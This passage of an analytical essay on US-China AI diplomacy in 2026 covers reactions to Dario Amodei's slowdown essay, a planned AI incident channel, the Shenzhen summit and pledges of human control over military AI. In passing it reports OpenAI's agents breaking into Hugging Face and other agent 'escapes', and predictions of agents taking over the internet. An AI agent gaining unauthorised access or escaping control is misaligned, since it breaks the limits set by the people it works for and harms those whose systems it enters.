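In June, *People's Daily* published a commentary that called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. The commentator wrote that competition and cooperation could coexist, and that the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" dividing the technology into rival spheres of influence. Tian considered the commentary one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of how AI fits into the relationship.

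Even in this friendly article, the commentator accused "some people" in the United States of having a "zero-sum mentality" and trying to "weaponise" AI through limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. The complaint was about American policy, not careless American developers. It came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Four days in September

The accusations were at their most intense between 12 and 15 September, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

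On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay asking the leading laboratories to slow down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

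The chip restrictions were meant to protect the American lead that Amodei hoped to use for safety, but they were also the part of his plan most likely to make Beijing refuse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

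In its "Cold War playbook" editorial on Sunday, *Global Times* said that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. But it also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to the Indian newspaper Mint. It rejected Amodei's plan but not the danger he described, which it used as an argument for including China.

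Chen Yixin's essay on AI and state security circulated the same day. Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying the United States was ahead of China.

On Monday the 14th, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's essay. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. The same day, Chinese regulators published their third safety framework, in which they warn at length about AI escaping human control.

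Trump went further that Monday than he had on Sunday. In a call with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a "hoax". He said the critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, which he said "could also be China". He also described efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

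Trump and *Global Times* both used the rivalry as a reason to reject Amodei's plan. Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while the newspaper thought the plan would contain it. Trump's remarks are the year's clearest recorded case of blame displacing concern about the danger of AI, because he treated the warning itself as something that might help China.

On Tuesday the 15th, Guo sounded quite different. He said AI was developing at "incredible speed" and countries needed to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control", Rediff reported. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

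Guo's apparent overnight reversal came in response to a different question. On Monday the reporter had asked about an essay that presented a Chinese lead as a danger. On Tuesday reporters asked about AI experts' fears of the technology. Guo dismissed the warning that came with restrictions on China and accepted the general one. Trump's remarks the day before may also have given Beijing a chance to look like the more responsible government. Two answers at press conferences are weak evidence, but they fit the more considered reactions of Sun Chenghao and Hu Xijin, who both took the danger seriously and distrusted the plan.

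### Talks within a week

The quarrel did not delay talks on AI, which American and Chinese officials had held by 21 September as part of their economic and trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI talks as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") counts this as the first round of the new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, chaired it, so economic negotiators handled AI safety on both sides. The American side had brought technical experts to the 2024 meeting. Senior negotiators can commit their governments more easily than engineers can, but they may also be more tempted to trade safety for something else.

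At the summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

The two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", The Straits Times reported, and Chinese officials continued to say "AI" in November.

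The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the American title doesn't show that the two sides agreed to discuss anything more extreme than the Chinese title suggests. The word would matter more if it meant what many researchers use it to mean, a future system far more capable than people, because an agreement to discuss such systems would be a significant step towards discussing loss of control.

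A more serious problem was that neither government had explained how the incident channel would work. The White House announcement gave no starting date, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents"). It didn't define an incident or specify what each side would have to tell the other.

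### What would count as an incident?

American specialists have suggested which incidents the planned US-China AI incident channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America for its article *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

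An agent that copied files from a Chinese company's server without harming anyone would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. With Triolo's lower threshold, each government could learn how agents escape before one does great damage. A channel with Chan's higher threshold would be closer to the nuclear hotline and would mainly keep leaders from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, though the affected government may struggle to tell them apart. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

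Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has reporting rules, but the loss-of-control category in California's law would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in because it injured nobody. If a similar break-in hit a Chinese company, Washington might have no information to pass on until the developer volunteered it.

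Reporting an incident would mean admitting to it, so governments have the same reason as companies to keep incidents quiet. A government will probably call the other side when it fears retaliation more than embarrassment, so the worst incidents are the most likely to be reported. It has much less reason to call about a small escape that the other side hasn't noticed, even though such escapes can be useful warnings, as OpenAI's were in May.

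Blame could therefore weaken the channel even though it did not stop the two sides from creating it. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but whether it survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Confidential reports would make it politically easier to admit an accident, but the public would know less.

### Shenzhen and the November round

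On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes contact between the two countries, that the new channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would go further than a hotline because they could help developers prevent accidents. In the same speech, he said the two countries would keep competing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

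Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power abroad without buying the restricted hardware. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

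Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His wording was close to that of China's safety framework, and he didn't blame American companies.

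The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but noted that he gave no details about what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

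Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the same day, saying that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement released after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control in general but does not specifically address military decisions. Neither government has explained which operations would count as major or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

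According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), Bessent said in the same interview that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. This was false, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier and Anthropic had reported a hacking campaign that used its own model. Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He led the American side of the AI dialogue, and he blamed Chinese models while describing an agreement with China's president.

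The two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, 聯合新聞網 reported, and their teams were discussing the agenda and who would attend. The announcement shows that both governments intended to continue, but not that the meeting took place or that loss of control was on the final agenda. After the September summit, however, Bessent had named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

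### Whose systems did they blame?

The main statements from September and November show who connected loss of control with the rival, and who did not.

| Speaker | Danger named | Whose systems or conduct blamed | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September | Agents taking over the internet; a Chinese lead | Leading laboratories' pace; China's government | Slow down, restrict chips, cooperate with China |
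| *Global Times*, 13 September | Containment of China, which it said would raise the risk of losing control | American policy and Anthropic | Include China in AI innovation and governance |
| Trump, 14 September | China overtaking the United States | Critics of AI, perhaps helped by China | Keep building |
| Guo, 14 September | Fear-mongering and confrontation | No country by name | Open and inclusive development |
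| Guo, 15 September | AI getting out of control | Nobody | Safeguards and a global framework, led by the UN |
| Xi, 19 November | AI escaping human control | Nobody | Closer communication and coordination |
| Trump, 20 November | AI that is "too super" | Nobody | Joint guardrails |
| Bessent, 20 November | Attacks using AI; autonomous military action | Chinese models, for the attacks | Stay ahead; keep humans in military decisions |

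Only Bessent directly blamed the other country's AI systems, and he did so over cyberattacks. When Guo and Xi spoke about losing control of AI, they treated it as a danger of the technology. Neither mentioned OpenAI, though China's security ministry had done so in August. Ministries and newspapers could make the accusation at home while the president and the foreign ministry kept talks possible.

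Guo named no one in his statement on the 14th, but his listeners knew he was blaming Amodei. Still, governments can cooperate more easily after a vague complaint than after an accusation that one of them has to answer.

### Did blame prevent, accompany or narrow the talks?

The idea that blame prevented cooperation fits the events of 2026 poorly. Officials held AI talks within a week of the September quarrel, and the leaders announced an incident channel days later. In November, a new chip restriction and a threat of retaliation didn't stop a third summit. However, agreeing to talk requires little of either government. They might have agreed on much more without the accusations, but there is no quieter year to compare with 2026.

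Blame and cooperation seem to have run in parallel, since the same people did both. Bessent led the dialogue on AI. His department also helped draft the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters. Beijing also kept complaining about American policy. In November the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged countries not to form closed blocs in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. That appeal repeated the main point of the "Iron Curtain" commentary.

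The evidence is mixed on whether blame narrowed cooperation. The agreements were certainly narrow, since they didn't require either country to slow down, open a laboratory to inspectors or accept limits on its models. VOA's experts did not expect the dialogue to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. Mutual accusations could explain the narrow scope, because a government that calls the other's developers thieves or reckless monopolists will find it hard to justify sharing much with them.

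But the talks might have been just as narrow without blame. On 28 September a reporter told Guo that the new mechanism looked more like the limited approach Washington preferred, focused on safety and warnings, than the broader international rules China had favoured. The reporter asked whether Beijing was changing its position, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the China–US AI dialogue mechanism"). Guo replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel. He also said Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026) ("Foreign ministry: willing to keep communicating with the US through the AI dialogue and other channels").

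If the reporter was right, the dialogue was narrow partly because Washington wanted it that way. Trump opposed what he called "globalist regulation" no matter who proposed it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, gave another explanation, which was that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and this makes any cooperation difficult. He thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

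Loss of control also remained a topic as the agenda for talks narrowed. A government using blame to avoid the subject would be unlikely to have listed uncontrollable agents for discussion. The two sides left out the harder tasks of limiting development and checking each other's promises, which would have been difficult even without the accusations.

### Trade, chips and the calendar

The order of events can't show that blame caused or prevented anything, because AI was only one part of a larger negotiation. The September summit also covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and American worries about rare earth shortages. The first two summits extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both leaders therefore had reasons unrelated to AI safety to keep relations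 calm.

Beijing had a reason to be friendly in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral" of more export controls. The Trump administration was divided over China, and she thought Trump himself was Xi's best option. If she is right, Xi might have welcomed an AI agreement mainly because it kept Trump on his side.

The summit dates also explain some of the timing. Officials who expect their leaders to meet in ten days need something for them to announce, and an incident channel is a relatively easy choice. The September quarrel may have done little damage because both governments had already committed to the summit, and it might have done more in a year without summits.

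Chan gave a different reason for Trump's willingness to talk, telling AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead gave him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. Confidence in winning could make cooperation easier, even though the race is usually an argument against it. It could also make cooperation fragile, because Trump might lose that confidence if a Chinese model caught up. Chan thought a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

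### Pressure at home

If Chan is right that Beijing will act seriously on AI safety only once it becomes a domestic priority, American accusations and appeals should both matter less than what Chinese leaders fear at home. The timing of the third safety framework is consistent with this. Regulators must have prepared it well before Amodei's essay appeared, and they published it during the quarrel without making it a reply to him.

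China's draft standard for AI agents and proposed export ban on AI attack tools also suggest that domestic concern is growing, but they don't prove that safety has become a priority on the scale Chan has in mind. A stronger test would be whether Chinese regulators delay a valuable model because its developer can't show it stays under control.

Chan's argument explains Washington's behaviour at least as well. Between September and November, Trump went from calling fears of AI a hoax to promising guardrails with Xi. China was no less of a rival, but technology outages at home had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked data centre growth, KJZZ reported.

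Some Americans who had argued for winning the race were also changing their emphasis. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in 2025 that America must win the AI war, published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from their "default path" to avoid one.

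Trump's change had limits. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".
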